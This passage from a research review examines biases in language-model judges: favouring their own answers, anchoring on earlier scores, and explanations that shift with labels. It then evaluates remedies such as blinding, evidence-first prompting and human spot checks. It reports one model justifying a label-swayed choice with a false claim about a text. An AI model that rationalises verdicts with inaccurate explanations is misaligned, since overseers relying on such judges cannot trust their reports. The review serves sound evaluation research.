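Chae and colleagues describe two other explanations from earlier research. Wataoka and colleagues argue that judges favour text they find predictable, which often includes their own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

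Some apparent self-preference is only a difference in quality or strictness. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, seven of the ten judges gave their own unlabelled selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. This preference disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They also found no significant effect when they analysed all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them.

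The two experiments may disagree because their judges saw different kinds of material. All the story ideas came from one list, so no selection contained a model's own wording. Ansari and colleagues' judges read complete medical answers, including their phrasing, layout and reasoning. This suggests that a model's habits in these areas are an important cause of self-preference, though the tasks and most of the models also differed. Sol may also sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their review by physicians, so it is unclear which judges were more accurate about the medical answers.

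When the researchers added the models' names for 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places, or about 8%, so most of the preference does not depend on labels. Names could still have had a large effect on the rankings, because the measure only compares a model's ranking of its own answers with everyone else's. If every judge moved a famous model's answers up by one place, the measure would not change.

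### Earlier scores and verdicts

Earlier judgements influence LLM judges even when those judgements contain no information. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark.

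The added information lowered scores for seven of the eight models, by amounts ranging from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The eighth model showed no clear change. Pass rates fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The earlier score itself may not have caused all of this, since learning that a text had already failed could also make a judge stricter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27 points, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

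Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had already classified for a company's compliance system. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without the old verdict and 11.3% with it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a false earlier verdict, which reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a verdict, it switched to the false verdict on 17, or 10%.

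That is a smaller share than the 34% of cases in which Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists gave up a correct judgement. But reading mammograms and classifying messages are very different tasks, and neither experiment tested both people and models, so the results don't show whether people or models are more easily swayed by an earlier verdict.

### Can the judge's explanation reveal the problem?

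Developers often ask an LLM judge to explain its verdict, partly so that people can check it, but the explanation may change to fit the label. In their larger experiment, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with the true labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5% of pairs.

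The arguments often reversed too. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, they used this point to support different passages in 30% of pairs, compared with 9% for clarity. These rates are approximate because language models also classified the arguments.

Language models favoured the human label even when they could check whether a text followed its rule by counting letters. GPT-4's lipogram was supposed to avoid the letter "e" but didn't. Models chose it in 23 of 36 judgements when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled as AI-written. GPT-4o Mini justified choosing it by wrongly claiming that it left out the letter "e".

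Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied verdicts and explanations together. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, reversed labels or a "placebo" badge that looked credible but conveyed nothing about quality. Most tests used two paraphrases by the same model, so the right verdict was usually a tie. The models' explanations often changed with the labels even when their verdicts did not.

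The effect on verdicts is harder to interpret. With an ordinary prompt, true labels moved verdicts towards the summary the label was expected to favour, and the placebo badge had a similar effect on several models. Reversed labels hardly moved verdicts the other way, although they should have if the models were following the labels. The main measure also gives the share of any change that went towards the label, not its size, so even the maximum score could reflect a tiny shift.

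### Which remedies worked?

As with people, the most reliable remedy is to remove labels and earlier scores beforehand. When that isn't possible, asking the model to ignore the information or reason more carefully has had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4.1:

| Prompt | Change in score for one summary | Change in accuracy on 219 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | −7.8 points |
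| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.63 | −5.5 points |
| Warning to disregard earlier scores | −0.46 | 0.0 points |

The warning prevented the average loss of accuracy on the messages, with a margin of error of about five points, but did not help with the summary. Step-by-step reasoning made the effect on the summary worse and did not clearly help with the messages. A warning that works for one task therefore needs a new test before use on another.

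Tapwal and colleagues had more success by making judges collect evidence first. The judges wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not edit. The researchers showed the judges reversed labels before their verdict and the true labels afterwards. The judges changed 5–22% of their verdicts after this correction, compared with 76–85% under the ordinary prompt.

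Part of this improvement probably came from ties. Without labels, judges that collected evidence before deciding declared a tie in 82–94% of cases, while those given the ordinary prompt almost never did. Ties were usually correct here, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will rarely change its verdict and may miss real differences. The method needs testing on summaries that clearly differ in quality.

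The evidence-first method also reduced the advantage of padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, verdicts in its favour rose by at most 2 percentage points with this method, compared with 4–11 points under the ordinary prompt. The rise was 9–14 points when the prompt asked judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency without fixing the evidence first. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error, so small differences between these methods may be due to chance.

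None of these methods directly addresses self-preference. In the medical experiment, a scoring rubric made little difference to it: it averaged 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel reduces the effect of each model's self-preference, but excluding models from judging their own answers removes it completely. On their figures, this exclusion would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. Excluding other models from the same family may also be worthwhile, since the researchers found that models similarly favour their own family's answers.

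### What machine judges can add to human review

LLM judges make blind review easier to organise. A program can remove the same names and earlier scores from 10,000 prompts and keep an exact record of the text given to the judge. If each judgement starts from a new prompt, the judge also has no access to the previous answer or to its own earlier verdict on the current one.

An organiser can have the same language model judge the same answer with a human label, an AI label and no label, then measure how much the verdict changes. This test is difficult with people because they would remember the answer and probably guess the test's purpose.

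The main disadvantage of using a single model is that its errors can affect every item it judges. Suppose bullet points raise some human reviewers' ratings and lower others', with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average rating from 25 such reviewers will typically be off by only 0.06 points. If a single model adds 0.3 points for bullet points, averaging 10,000 of its ratings will not reduce that error.

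Using several models helps only if their errors differ. All 13 models in the first Queneau experiment favoured the human label, so a panel of them would have kept the bias. All four of Germani and Spitale's model judges agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China. These results show that models from different companies can share a bias, though they don't show how often models make the same factual mistakes.

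People can check for such errors by scoring a random sample of answers without seeing the model's scores. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of one point, 200 answers are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.14 points. The comparison will miss any biases that the reviewers share with the model. But reviewers can find problems that repeated scoring by the same model would not, such as a false medical claim that the model keeps marking as correct.
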